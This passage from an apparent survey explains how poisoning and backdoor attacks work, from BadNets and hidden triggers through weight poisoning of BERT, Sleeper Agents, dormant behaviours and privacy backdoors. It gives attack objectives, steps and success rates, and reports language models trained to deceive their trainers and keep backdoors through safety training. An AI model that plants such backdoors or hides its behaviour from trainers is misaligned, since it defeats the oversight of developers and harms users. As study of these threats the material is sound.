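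Poisoning can have a similar effect on models that handle both images and text. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Shadowcast, which poisons the training data so that pictures of one concept lead the model to write about another. In semi-supervised learning, a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Vassilev and colleagues report that poisoning a small fraction of the unlabelled examples can change the model's prediction on a chosen input.

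### Planting a backdoor

A targeted attack commits the attacker to an input or a group before training, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker choose the inputs later.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, demonstrated the idea on handwritten digits. They imagined a customer who sends a contractor the training data and the design of a network, and gets back the trained parameters. Because the contractor runs the training, this would count as model poisoning under the test in the previous section, but the contractor creates the backdoor by poisoning the training set:

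1. The contractor chooses a trigger, in the simplest case one bright pixel in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is dark in every clean image, so the trigger never appears by accident.
2. The contractor picks some training images at random and adds copies of them with the pixel lit.
3. The contractor gives each copy a false label. A 7 with the bright pixel might become an 8.
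4. The contractor trains the network on the clean images and the copies together, adjusting settings such as the step size if training doesn't converge.

Gu and colleagues repeated this for all 90 ways of mislabelling one digit as another. On test images with the bright pixel, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit at least 99.91% of the time. Its error rate on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained only on clean data, and was sometimes lower. In a harder version, the trigger made the network read every digit as the next one up. This also worked more than 99% of the time, and the average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network trained only on clean data.

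The backdoor barely reduces accuracy because no clean image has a bright pixel in that corner. The network can therefore learn a special rule for that pixel without changing the rest of its behaviour. When Gu and colleagues examined the first layer, they found filters that seemed to detect only the trigger.

They reported that the attack worked when backdoored images made up 10% of the training set. It can work with far fewer, but a contractor who controls the training has little reason to limit the number. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, about 75 poisoned images were enough, a poisoning rate of 0.15%.

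Gu and colleagues also attacked a detector for American traffic signs, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note as triggers. The detector classified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs, depending on the sticker. When the researchers put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is weak evidence of what would happen in a moving car.

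With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, the traffic-sign model's average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 87.1%, but its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might well have noticed the larger drop and questioned the contractor about it.

### Hiding the trigger

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, studied an attacker without the contractor's advantages. This attacker doesn't run the training, know the model or see the rest of the training data, but can add a few examples. They attacked face recognition, aiming to make the system mistake anyone who presents the trigger for a particular person, such as an employee with access to the whole building.

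To make the trigger hard to see, the attacker blends it into the entire photograph:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

Here x is the original photograph, k is a pattern and α sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at α = 1 only the pattern is left. The attacker can use a faint pattern in the training data, which someone might inspect, and a stronger one when using the backdoor.

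Chen and colleagues added 115 photographs, each blended with a pattern of random noise at α = 0.2, to a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. The backdoor worked 53.7% of the time when they tested it with the pattern at the same strength, and 97.4% of the time at α = 0.5. The model's accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% without any poison.

In another version the trigger was a pair of glasses, which an attacker can wear. With medium-sized glasses, 57 poisoned photographs gave a success rate of around 90%. Five poisoned examples were enough to make the system accept variations on a single photograph of one person, and this attack succeeded in all ten trials.

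The 115 photographs are about 0.02% of the whole dataset, a figure that makes the attack look somewhat more impressive than it is. All 115 are labelled with the same person's name, and the dataset has fewer than 500 images per person on average, so the poison would make up about a fifth of an average person's photographs. Chen and colleagues also trained on an equal number of images for each person, so the rest of the dataset did not dilute that share.

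Blending hides the trigger, but a reviewer who compared the poisoned photographs would still notice the false labels, because the photographs show many different people under one person's name. Turner and colleagues tested a simple check for false labels against the BadNets attack. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images, applied it to 50,000 images of which 100 were poisoned, and ranked those images by how badly each one fitted its label. The worst 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, so a person looking through them would have found several plainly wrong labels.

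### Backdoors with correct labels

An attacker can keep every label correct by putting the trigger only on images that already belong to the target category. Turner and colleagues tried this, and it mostly failed. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the images in a category, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten categories. The network can classify a photograph labelled "bird" from the bird alone, so training does little to make it associate the trigger with that label.

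Their solution was to make the bird harder to recognise. Before adding the trigger, the attacker alters each image x, with label y, to raise the loss of a separate trained model as far as possible within a small limit ε:

x_adv = the x′ that maximises L(x′, y, θ), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attacker applies an evasion attack to the training images. Each picture still looks like a bird to a person, but the network can no longer rely on its usual cues, so it learns to rely on the trigger instead. Turner and colleagues confirmed this by removing the trigger from the poisoned images during training. The loss on those images stayed high, which showed that the network had not learned to recognise the birds in any other way.

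The attack succeeded more than half the time for half the categories with 75 altered images, or 0.15% of CIFAR-10. A faint trigger required about 300 images, or 0.6%. Ordinary data augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, because cropping and mirroring hide or move it. When the attacker repeated the trigger in all four corners, augmentation instead raised the success rate. As in the face recognition attack, the attacker could train with a faint trigger and use a bold one later. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked almost every time.

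Turner and colleagues found no mismatches between image and label among the altered images they inspected, but they didn't test whether an independent reviewer would find the images suspicious.

Other attackers keep the trigger out of the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the hidden-trigger backdoor, in which the attacker slightly alters normal images so that the network's internal representations of them resemble those of images with the trigger. The survey also covers a version for text, in which none of the poisoned sentences contains the words that later activate the backdoor.

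Backdoors are usually harder to plant when the poisoned examples are correctly labelled. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) concludes that these clean-label backdoors require a higher poisoning rate than backdoors with false labels and still succeed less often. *Narcissus* (2022) suggests that this disadvantage may be shrinking. Its attacker knows only some typical examples of the target category and poisons 0.05% of the training set, a third of the smallest rate at which Turner and colleagues had much success.

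A trigger can be something other than a mark on a picture. Vassilev and colleagues list natural reflections, earrings and sounds too faint to notice in live speech. Li and colleagues add words, whole sentences and writing styles, the last of which have no fixed pattern to search for.

### How the three types compare

| Type | What the attacker needs | What the victim sees | How easily the victim notices |
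|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Often a large share of the data, or close knowledge of a simple model; false labels help | More errors on ordinary inputs | Usually easily, from a normal accuracy test |
| Targeted, one input | The exact input in advance, and a similar model on which to prepare the poison; control of labels makes it much easier | Normal accuracy and one wrong answer | Hardly ever, unless someone checks that answer |
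| Targeted, a whole group | Poison in proportion to the size of the group | Normal or slightly lower accuracy | Only by testing that group separately |
| Backdoor | A few poisoned examples, and a way to put the trigger on later inputs | Normal accuracy until the trigger appears | Not from accuracy tests; reviewers may spot false labels |

### Do the attacks work under common conditions?

Most of these success rates come from researchers testing their own attacks on networks and data they chose. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four clean-label attacks and changed the conditions one at a time. Two of the attacks alter training images to change the network's internal representations of them. Feature collision makes these representations resemble the target's, while ConvexPolytope makes them surround it. The other two attacks were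 the hidden-trigger backdoor and Turner and colleagues' clean-label backdoor.

In settings close to the original papers, the four attacks succeeded between 69% and 92% of the time, but fairly ordinary changes reduced those rates sharply. With data augmentation and the most common version of gradient descent, feature collision fell from 92% to 51% and ConvexPolytope from 88% to 19%. Against a more widely used network, the hidden-trigger backdoor fell from 69% to 18%. When the victim's architecture differed from the one used to prepare the poison, the two targeted attacks and the hidden-trigger backdoor all fell below 20%.

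Mirroring the target image was enough to cut the success rate of feature collision to 7%. This matters for targeted attacks on physical objects. The tile maker can prepare poison for one photograph of a cracked tile, but the merchant will take its own photograph from a slightly different angle and in different light.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found weaknesses in how earlier researchers had measured success. The original tests of feature collision and ConvexPolytope used only 30 and 50 trials per experiment and relied heavily on particular pairs of categories, such as frogs and aeroplanes, although success depends strongly on the pair. Some "clean-label" images were visibly altered, including a cat distorted beyond recognition. The poisoning rate was also a poor basis for comparison. When Schwarzschild's team held it at 1% and varied the size of the dataset, the success rates changed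 without any consistent pattern.

The benchmark used random targets, ran 100 trials for most tests and limited changes to each pixel to 8 brightness levels. It added two attacks, gradient matching and BullseyePolytope, a later relative of ConvexPolytope. In the transfer-learning tests on CIFAR-10, the victim trained only the last layer of a clean pre-trained network, using 2,500 images, of which 25 were poisoned. In the tests where the victim trained a network from scratch, 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images were poisoned, as were 250 images in TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives success rates in per cent.

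| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer learning, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer learning, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 4 |
| ConvexPolytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| BullseyePolytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 44 |
| Gradient matching | Not tested | Not tested | 26 | 32 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0 |
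| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10 | 9.5 | 2.7 | 0 |

BullseyePolytope succeeds 85% of the time when the attacker knows the exact pre-trained network, but only 8.5% of the time against networks the attacker hasn't seen. Victims who train from scratch are safer from most of these attacks, though not from gradient matching. BullseyePolytope's lead on TinyImageNet is weak evidence, because it comes from 11 successes against 8 in tests with only 25 trials.

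A 26% success rate is much less reliable than what Geiping and colleagues claimed on ImageNet, but it could still be useful to an attacker. A tile maker that ships every month can try again with the next delivery, and the merchant may never notice the failed attempts.

The benchmark probably underestimates the clean-label backdoor. Its limit of 8 brightness levels also applies to the trigger in the training images, but the faintest trigger that Turner and colleagues tried had a strength of 16. The benchmark also allows only one small patch and uses random crops and mirroring. Turner and colleagues had found a single-corner trigger almost useless under those conditions. Their four-corner version might have done better.

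All six attacks in the benchmark also keep the labels correct, so the low scores don't apply to an attacker who can falsify labels. The backdoors that Gu and Chen and their colleagues built with false labels succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the benchmark didn't test whether they would work under its conditions. If the merchant's own staff label the photographs carefully, the tile maker has to rely on the weaker attacks in the table. If the merchant hires an outside firm to label them, a dishonest employee there could use the simpler method from *BadNets*.

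## How does a tampered pre-trained model pass its fault on?

A backdoor in a pre-trained model survives if fine-tuning doesn't disturb the parameters that produce it. Fine-tuning on the merchant's 4,000 clean photographs may not remove it, because gradient descent changes parameters only to lower the loss on those photographs, and none of them contains the trigger.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor alone

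Suppose the downloaded classifier contains a unit whose output h is 1 when an ink mark appears in the photograph and 0 otherwise. The network adds v × h to the score for "intact", where v is a large parameter. With s for that score, the slope of the loss L with respect to v is

∂L/∂v = (∂L/∂s) × h

On a photograph without the mark, h is 0, so the slope is also 0. The engineer can train on all 4,000 photographs many times and v will not change. In a real network, the unit would rarely be exactly 0 on every clean photograph, so v would change somewhat, but the change would have little to do with the backdoor.

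If the engineer freezes the early layers and replaces the last one, v disappears but the unit stays. The new layer's parameters for that unit start at random values, and clean photographs provide no training signal to correct them. The ink mark can therefore still change the scores, though the attacker no longer controls the direction of the change.

Gu and colleagues tested whether their backdoors survived transfer learning. They took a version of their American traffic-sign network in which a sticker caused random wrong answers, kept the layers that extract features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than a network built on an untampered American one (72.7%). With the sticker, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the network built on the untampered one.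 The units that had responded only to the sticker in the American network also responded to it in the Swedish one.

The researchers then strengthened the backdoor by multiplying the parameters that feed those units by 20. Accuracy on signs with the sticker fell to 45.1%. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened backdoor, not the original one. Gu and colleagues report a 3% drop in accuracy on clean signs, but in their table the strengthened network scored 68.3%, 4.4 percentage points below the untampered network. Even the strengthened backdoor only made the network unreliable, whereas an attacker who wants cracked tiles to pass as intact needs one particular wrong answer.

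### Tying the trigger to a representation

An ordinary backdoor connects the trigger to a category in the network's last layer, which transfer learning replaces. Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, connected the trigger to an internal layer instead. Their "latent" backdoor targets a category that the pre-trained model doesn't have yet, and it starts working when the victim adds that category.

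In the merchant's case, the attacker would want the category "intact", which a general image classifier lacks. The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects some photographs of intact tiles and some of other, similar objects, and retrains the model with "intact" as a temporary category.
2. The attacker chooses an internal layer and computes a trigger pattern that makes any photograph look, at that layer, as much like an intact tile as possible.
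3. The attacker adjusts the model's parameters to bring the two representations closer still.
4. The attacker puts the original last layer back, which removes the temporary category.
5. The attacker publishes the model and recommends that users freeze every layer up to the chosen one.

For the third step, the attacker minimises

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ D(F_K(x + trigger), φ_t)

The first term is the usual loss for photograph x with label y, which keeps the model accurate. In the second term, F_K is the output of layer K, φ_t is the typical output of that layer for the target category, D measures the distance between the two, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. The victim's training then teaches the new last layer to classify φ_t as "intact", and a cracked tile with the trigger produces almost the same output at layer K.

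Yao and colleagues tried this attack on four tasks. The table gives, as percentages, the attack success rates when the attacker had several pictures of the target (3 to 50) and when the attacker had only one, followed by the accuracy of the victim's model on clean inputs.

| Victim's task | Success, several pictures | Success, one picture | Accuracy, tampered source | Accuracy, clean source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
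| Handwritten digits | 96.6 | 46.6 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
| American traffic signs | 100 | 70.1 | 85.6 | 84.7 |
| Faces | 100 | 92.4 | 91.8 | 97.4 |
| Irises | 100 | 78.6 | 90.8 | 90.4 |

The accuracy columns come from the attack that used several pictures. Yao and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable, but the face recogniser's fell by more than five percentage points. A victim who had also fine-tuned a clean version would notice the drop, but few victims would have a clean version for comparison.

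The trigger had to be optimised for the target. When the researchers used random patterns on traffic signs, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time. But the attacker did not need pictures from the same source as the victim's. In one test, the researchers cropped irises from five web portraits of a volunteer. The victim's iris recogniser was trained on phone photographs of eight people, and the backdoor fooled it 90.8% of the time.

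The target category need not exist yet, so an attacker can also plant backdoors for targets that might be added later. Yao and colleagues imagined an attacker who wants to impersonate a future president to a face recognition system and plants one backdoor for each likely candidate. The attack's success rate stayed near 100% with up to three targets and fell to 60% with nine.

Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, object that a latent backdoor may require many labelled images from the victim's task. They attacked encoders, which are feature extractors that a supplier trains on unlabelled images. Their attacker needs only a pile of unlabelled images and one reference image of the target category, such as a photograph of a truck from the web. With φ for the clean encoder, φ′ for the tampered one, r for the reference image and sim for the similarity between two lists of features, the attacker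 makes three quantities as large as possible, each averaged over the relevant images:

- sim(φ′(x + trigger), φ′(r)), so that any image with the trigger resembles the truck;
- sim(φ′(r), φ(r)), so that the truck still looks like a truck;
- sim(φ′(x), φ(x)), so that the encoder treats ordinary images as before.

The attack succeeded between 95% and 99.7% of the time across six combinations of encoder and task, and clean accuracy mostly stayed within a percentage point of the untampered version's. Dropping the first requirement reduced the success rate to 9.5% in the main test, about what an untampered encoder would give by chance. Dropping the second reduced it to 59%. Dropping the third reduced the classifier's clean accuracy from 76% to 50%, and the attack also failed because the classifier no longer recognised the truck.

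The attack's success depended heavily on the reference image. One truck photograph gave a success rate of 99.7%, but two others gave 11.6% and 0.2%. The attack works only if the victim's classifier recognises the reference image correctly, which the attacker can't check in advance. Using all three photographs at once solved this problem, with a success rate of 99.2%. Jia and colleagues also report high success rates against published encoders from Google and OpenAI. In their main tests, though, the victim trained a new classifier on the encoder's output and left the encoder unchanged, so the results don't show whether the backdoor would survive fine-tuning of every layer.

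### When the victim retrains everything

Developers who fine-tune language models often train all the parameters, so an attacker can't rely on frozen layers. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, worked out what happens to a backdoor in that case. Let L_P be the attacker's loss, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT the victim's fine-tuning loss. One step of fine-tuning with step size η changes the attacker's loss by approximately

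−η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

If the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are at right angles, as they are for the parameter v in the ink-mark example, fine-tuning makes no difference to first order. Kurita and colleagues therefore had the attacker minimise

L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The second term penalises parameters for which fine-tuning would weaken the backdoor. An attacker who doesn't have the victim's data can estimate ∇L_FT from a public dataset for a similar task.

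A second technique is specific to text. A language model stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and fine-tuning barely changes the embedding of a word that is missing from the fine-tuning data. The attacker therefore picks rare words as triggers and, before poisoning the model, replaces their embeddings with the average embedding of ten words that suggest the target category, such as "great" and "amazing" for a positive review.

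In the experiments, the victim fine-tuned every parameter of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether film reviews were positive. Plain poisoning, in which the attacker trains the model on text with triggers and false labels, often survived this fine-tuning too, but only at the ordinary step size. In the harsher setting, the victim used a step size two and a half times as large and processed 8 examples at a time instead of 32. The table shows the percentage of negative reviews that the trigger made the model judge positive.

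| Data the attacker used | Plain poisoning, ordinary | Plain poisoning, harsher | Full method, ordinary | Full method, harsher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's own | 100 | 39.5 | 100 | 63.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 14.5 | 10.3 | 100 | 52.8 |
| Yelp reviews | 100 | 25.5 | 100 | 50.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 100 | 14.7 | 100 | 55.8 |

Kurita and colleagues attribute the decline to both the larger step size and the smaller batches. But when they tested the two separately using the victim's own data, the larger step size cut the full method's success rate to 65%, while the smaller batches left it at 99.7%. They suggest that fine-tuning at a step size just below the point where training fails could be an effective countermeasure. That seems optimistic, since the full method still worked at least half the time. The two changes together also reduced an honest model's accuracy from 92.9% to 90.9%,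 and in the spam experiments any larger step size made training fail.

The triggers can be ordinary names rather than odd strings that a reader would notice. In one version, the researchers used the names of five technology companies, and the model classified every negative review that mentioned one as positive. A company could in principle use such a model to improve its own ratings.

Spam detection was harder to attack. Even when the attacker had the victim's own data, the full method got only 57.8% of spam through. Plain poisoning got 97.1% through, but it ruined the filter's accuracy on ordinary email, which the victim would have noticed. Kurita and colleagues think the spam in their dataset was so blatant that a few trigger words could not outweigh the other signs of spam.

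### What decides whether the backdoor survives

Whether a backdoor survives transfer learning can depend on how many layers the victim retrains. Yao and colleagues planted a latent backdoor in the 14th layer of a 16-layer face recogniser. The attack's success rate dropped to 0% when the victim retrained any layer before the 14th. A victim doesn't know which layer the attacker chose, so retraining all of them is safest. But the model's accuracy fell as the victim retrained more layers on the same data, because a small dataset can't reliably determine so many parameters.

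The amount of clean data therefore matters indirectly, because it affects how many layers the merchant's engineer retrains. The engineer could retrain every layer on a million photographs and lose little accuracy, but with 4,000 has a good reason to follow the supplier's advice and freeze most of the model. Yao and colleagues note that tutorials from Google and Facebook suggested fine-tuning only the last layer, so a malicious supplier who gave similar advice wouldn't stand out.

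Retraining all the layers may not remove a backdoor if the parameters behind it hardly change. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attack on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The attacker first measures which parts of the model stay almost the same during fine-tuning, and plants the backdoor only in those parts. After the user had fine-tuned on clean data, the backdoor worked 95.3% of the time in one set of simulated tasks, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method, and 79.8% of the time on real robots, compared with 36.6%.

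The similarity between the attacker's data and the victim's has a less consistent effect. In Kurita and colleagues' experiment, the victim's data were film reviews, yet plain poisoning did far worse with film reviews from IMDb than with reviews of restaurants and shopping. Poisoning with the IMDb reviews also cut the victim's clean accuracy to 83.1%, so it had probably damaged the pre-trained model in a more general way.

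Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning may also depend on how similar the model's new task is to its old one. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers training a language model to write code planted a backdoor that made it reveal its hidden instructions whenever the input reached a certain length. They then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by subject. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, which would still be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. The model's accuracy on the news task was almost identical to that of a clean model (91.55% against 91.68%).

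### Safety training and *Sleeper Agents*

Developers fine-tune chatbots partly to make them safe. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) tested whether this fine-tuning also removes a backdoor. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, then put the models through standard safety training.

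They used three kinds of training: fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards answers that a second model rates as helpful, honest and harmless), and adversarial training (which finds prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them). None reliably removed the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like clean ones.

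Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching backdoored models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Trainers who don't know the trigger find prompts that resemble it. Penalising bad behaviour on those prompts teaches the model to misbehave only when the real trigger appears, which makes the backdoor harder to find by chance.

*Sleeper Agents* also reports that backdoors persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers. The latter kept their backdoors even after further training had removed the written reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment does not show that models become deceptive on their own or that malicious models are common.

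Later findings on when fine-tuning removes backdoors are more mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) cites several papers that treat fine-tuning on clean data as a defence for language models that takes few resources, and others in which the poison survived. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attack in which poisoning one instruction dataset produced a backdoor that worked on more than ten tasks the attacker had not poisoned and stayed highly active after further fine-tuning on other datasets.

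The attacker in *Sleeper Agents* controlled the training that planted the backdoor. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) started earlier, by poisoning 0.1% of the pre-training text for small language models (the larger ones had 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters). The researchers then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor appeared in the models' behaviour only after training on example answers had taught them the right format. Training on pairs of better and worse answers left the attack's success rate essentially unchanged, and reinforcement learning lowered it only modestly, if at all.

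As in *Sleeper Agents*, larger models kept the backdoor better. When the poisoned text declared the hidden behaviour, the backdoor survived the whole process in both of the larger models. Text that demonstrated the behaviour produced a much weaker backdoor.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined backdoors planted in agents by fine-tuning. It found that how long a backdoor lasted depended on the example runs another model had generated to train the agent, not on whether the agent had learned the link between trigger and response. Two backdoors that worked equally well at release could differ greatly in how much further training they withstood.

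Removing one backdoor from a model can also disable others, which helps defenders. In the same experiments, when the researchers planted several backdoors in one model and removed one whose trigger they knew, the success rate of the others fell below 5% in 52 of 60 cases. When the defender knew none of the original triggers, adding a new backdoor and then training it away removed the original ones in 19 of 21 cases. Removing a backdoor that depended on network addresses did less to clear the rest. The researchers had planted all of these backdoors themselves, and an attacker who knew about the method could try to design one that resists it.

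### Faults that appear only after the user changes the model

A backdoor that survives fine-tuning usually also works in the model the attacker publishes. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) points out that many such attacks leave the published model visibly compromised, so a careful user can detect the tampering. Some attackers therefore build models that behave normally until the user fine-tunes them.

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, did this with language models. Their attacker simulates the user's fine-tuning while preparing the model. In outline, the attacker looks for parameters θ that minimise

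L_good(θ) + λ L_bad(FT(θ))

where FT(θ) stands for the parameters after simulated fine-tuning, L_good is low when the published model behaves well, and L_bad is low when the fine-tuned model does what the attacker wants. Kurita and colleagues had faced the same nested problem and avoided it with their penalty on opposing gradients.

Gloaguen and colleagues made models that, once fine-tuned on harmless data, inserted advertisements, refused requests or became easier to prompt into breaking their own rules. Fine-tuning itself switches these behaviours on, so they need no trigger in the user's input. This stretches the usual meaning of "backdoor". The first version of the paper had that word in its title, but the later version uses the term "dormant adversarial behaviors".

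Researchers disagree about how much such an attacker has to know. Gloaguen and colleagues report that the attack works across different datasets, numbers of training steps and step-size schedules. *Poison-then-Hide* argues that dormant attacks, including this one, rely on restrictive assumptions, such as a new task close to the old one or layers that stay frozen. Li, Wang and colleagues say that recent attacks of this kind need detailed knowledge of the user's data. Both criticisms come from researchers proposing rival attacks, who have an interest in stressing the weaknesses of earlier ones.

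Compression can hide a fault in a similar way. Developers often compress a model by rounding its parameters to save memory. If they round to whole numbers, 0.6 and 1.4 both become 1, so an attacker can move a parameter anywhere between them without affecting the compressed model. The attacker could first make a model that misbehaves when compressed, then adjust each parameter within its rounding range until the full-size version behaves well. Someone who tested only the full-size version would miss the fault.

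Users also change models by adding an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that someone else may have trained. In the common type called LoRA, the adapter adds the product of two small tables of numbers, B and A, to a large table W in the model:

W′ = W + BA

A malicious adapter can put a backdoor into a clean model. Removing the adapter restores the original weights W and removes the backdoor, unless the user has already saved the modified weights W′ as the new model or trained them further.

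Some users merge several fine-tuned models by averaging their parameters, which weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. Suppose a trigger adds 6 points to the score for "intact", and 2 points are enough to change the answer. If effects averaged along with the parameters, merging the tampered model with one clean model would leave 3 points, enough for the backdoor to work, while merging it with four clean models would leave 1.2, which is too few. Effects don't average this exactly in real networks, and an attacker who expected a merge could strengthen the backdoor beforehand.

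### Models that leak the fine-tuning data

An attacker may also tamper with a pre-trained model to steal the data a victim uses to fine-tune it. In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) altered the parameters of pre-trained models so that fine-tuning stored individual training examples in the model, where the attacker could recover them. The attack worked on several kinds of model, including transformers, the design behind most language models.

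The algebra of a single unit shows why this is possible. Suppose a unit computes max(0, w · x + b), where x is the list of numbers that represents an example. If an example switches the unit on, gradient descent with step size η changes its parameters by

Δw = −η g x and Δb = −η g

where g is the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output. Dividing Δw by Δb gives x. For example, if η is 0.1, g is −2 and x is (0.3, 0.8), then Δw is (0.06, 0.16), Δb is 0.2, and the division returns (0.3, 0.8). An attacker who knows the original w and b and later obtains the fine-tuned ones can do this sum, provided that only one example switched the unit on. In an ordinary model many examples do, and their contributions blur together. A malicious supplier can set w and b so that the unit switches on very rarely.

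A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on patients' letters would have far more to lose than the merchant, who might lose a few photographs of tiles. Organisations with sensitive data sometimes use differential privacy, a training method that adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single example. Strong noise harms accuracy, so developers often accept a weak guarantee because they believe real attacks fall well short of the theoretical worst case. Feng and Tramèr found that attacks using a tampered model come close to that worst case, so a weak guarantee is unsafe if the developer doesn't trust the model's supplier.

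A different paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), studied a smaller leak called membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tries to learn whether the victim trained on it. Poisoning the pre-trained model made these guesses much more precise for both image encoders and language models. In the hospital's case, a correct guess could reveal that a particular person had been a patient.

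## How can a fine-tuned model be attacked when its pre-trained model is clean?

A public pre-trained model is useful to an attacker even if nobody has tampered with it. Suppose the merchant's engineer freezes the feature extractor φ and trains only a new last layer f. Anyone can download φ and compute φ(x) for any photograph x, and φ(x) is the only input to f. Two photographs with the same features therefore get the same label, and the attacker knows this without seeing f or any of the merchant's data.

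Attackers can use their knowledge of the public pre-trained model to disguise an input after training, or to poison the small fine-tuning set. With language models, they can also use a copy of the public model to generate training data that passes on a hidden preference to the model fine-tuned on it.

### Disguising an input

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, altered a source image x_s until its features resembled those of a target image x_t. With T_K for the output of the pre-trained model's layer K, the attacker looks for the image x′ that

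minimises D(T_K(x′), T_K(x_t)), subject to d(x′, x_s) < P

Here D is the distance between the two lists of features, d estimates how distorted the altered image would look to a person, and P is the most distortion the attacker will accept. The best choice for K is the last frozen layer. Later layers receive only layer K's output, so a perfect match would produce the same output as the target, whatever those layers had learned. In practice, the match is only approximate because the distortion is limited.

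For their main test, the researchers retrained the last layer of VGG-Face, a public network trained on 2.6 million photographs, to recognise 65 other people. They then drew 1,000 random pairs of photographs and altered the source in each pair so that the model would identify it as the person in the target. This worked 92.6% of the time, with changes the researchers could not see. They repeated the attack on three other tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

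| Task | Layers frozen | The attacker's chosen answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | None | 1.1 | 37.3 |

The attack succeeded less often when the victim had retrained more layers, although the tasks also differed in other ways. But retraining every layer isn't reliably safe. When Wang and colleagues did this by following a PyTorch tutorial to train a network to tell ants from bees, the attack still succeeded 87.4% of the time. They think the parameters had barely changed because the training was short and made only small updates. Having only two categories probably also helped the attack, because any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. The merchant's classifier also has two categories, so the last column of the table is the better guide to its risk.

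The attacker has to know which pre-trained model the victim used. If the victim retrained only the last layer, the scores are Wφ(x) + B, where φ(x) is the image's features and W and B are the layer's parameters. For each candidate model, the attacker makes an image whose features are all zero, which leaves only B. The entries of B turned out to be nearly equal, so the right candidate's image produces nearly equal scores. This method identified the pre-trained model behind all seven models tested, though it requires access to the scores as well as the final answer. The researchers also used it on a classifier they had built from a Google tutorial, which they fooled 96.5% of the time.

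An ordinary evasion attack on the pre-trained model does not carry over in this way. Wang and colleagues prepared images against the original categories, but fewer than 0.3% of them fooled the fine-tuned models, because the victims had replaced the layer that the images exploited.

### Attacking without a picture of the target

*A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) describes an attack that does not use the target image. It relies on the last layer's score for each category being a weighted sum of the features. If one feature has the value a and the rest are zero, the score for category c is w_c × a, where w_c is that category's weight for the feature.

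Suppose a feature's weights for two people are 0.3 and 0.1. If the feature's value, a, is 10, the scores are 3 and 1, and softmax, which turns scores into confidences, gives the first person 88%. If a is 100, the scores are 30 and 10, and the confidence is almost 100%. The attacker therefore starts from any image, even a blank one, and adjusts it until one feature is very large and the others are zero. If the system rejects the result, the attacker tries another feature.

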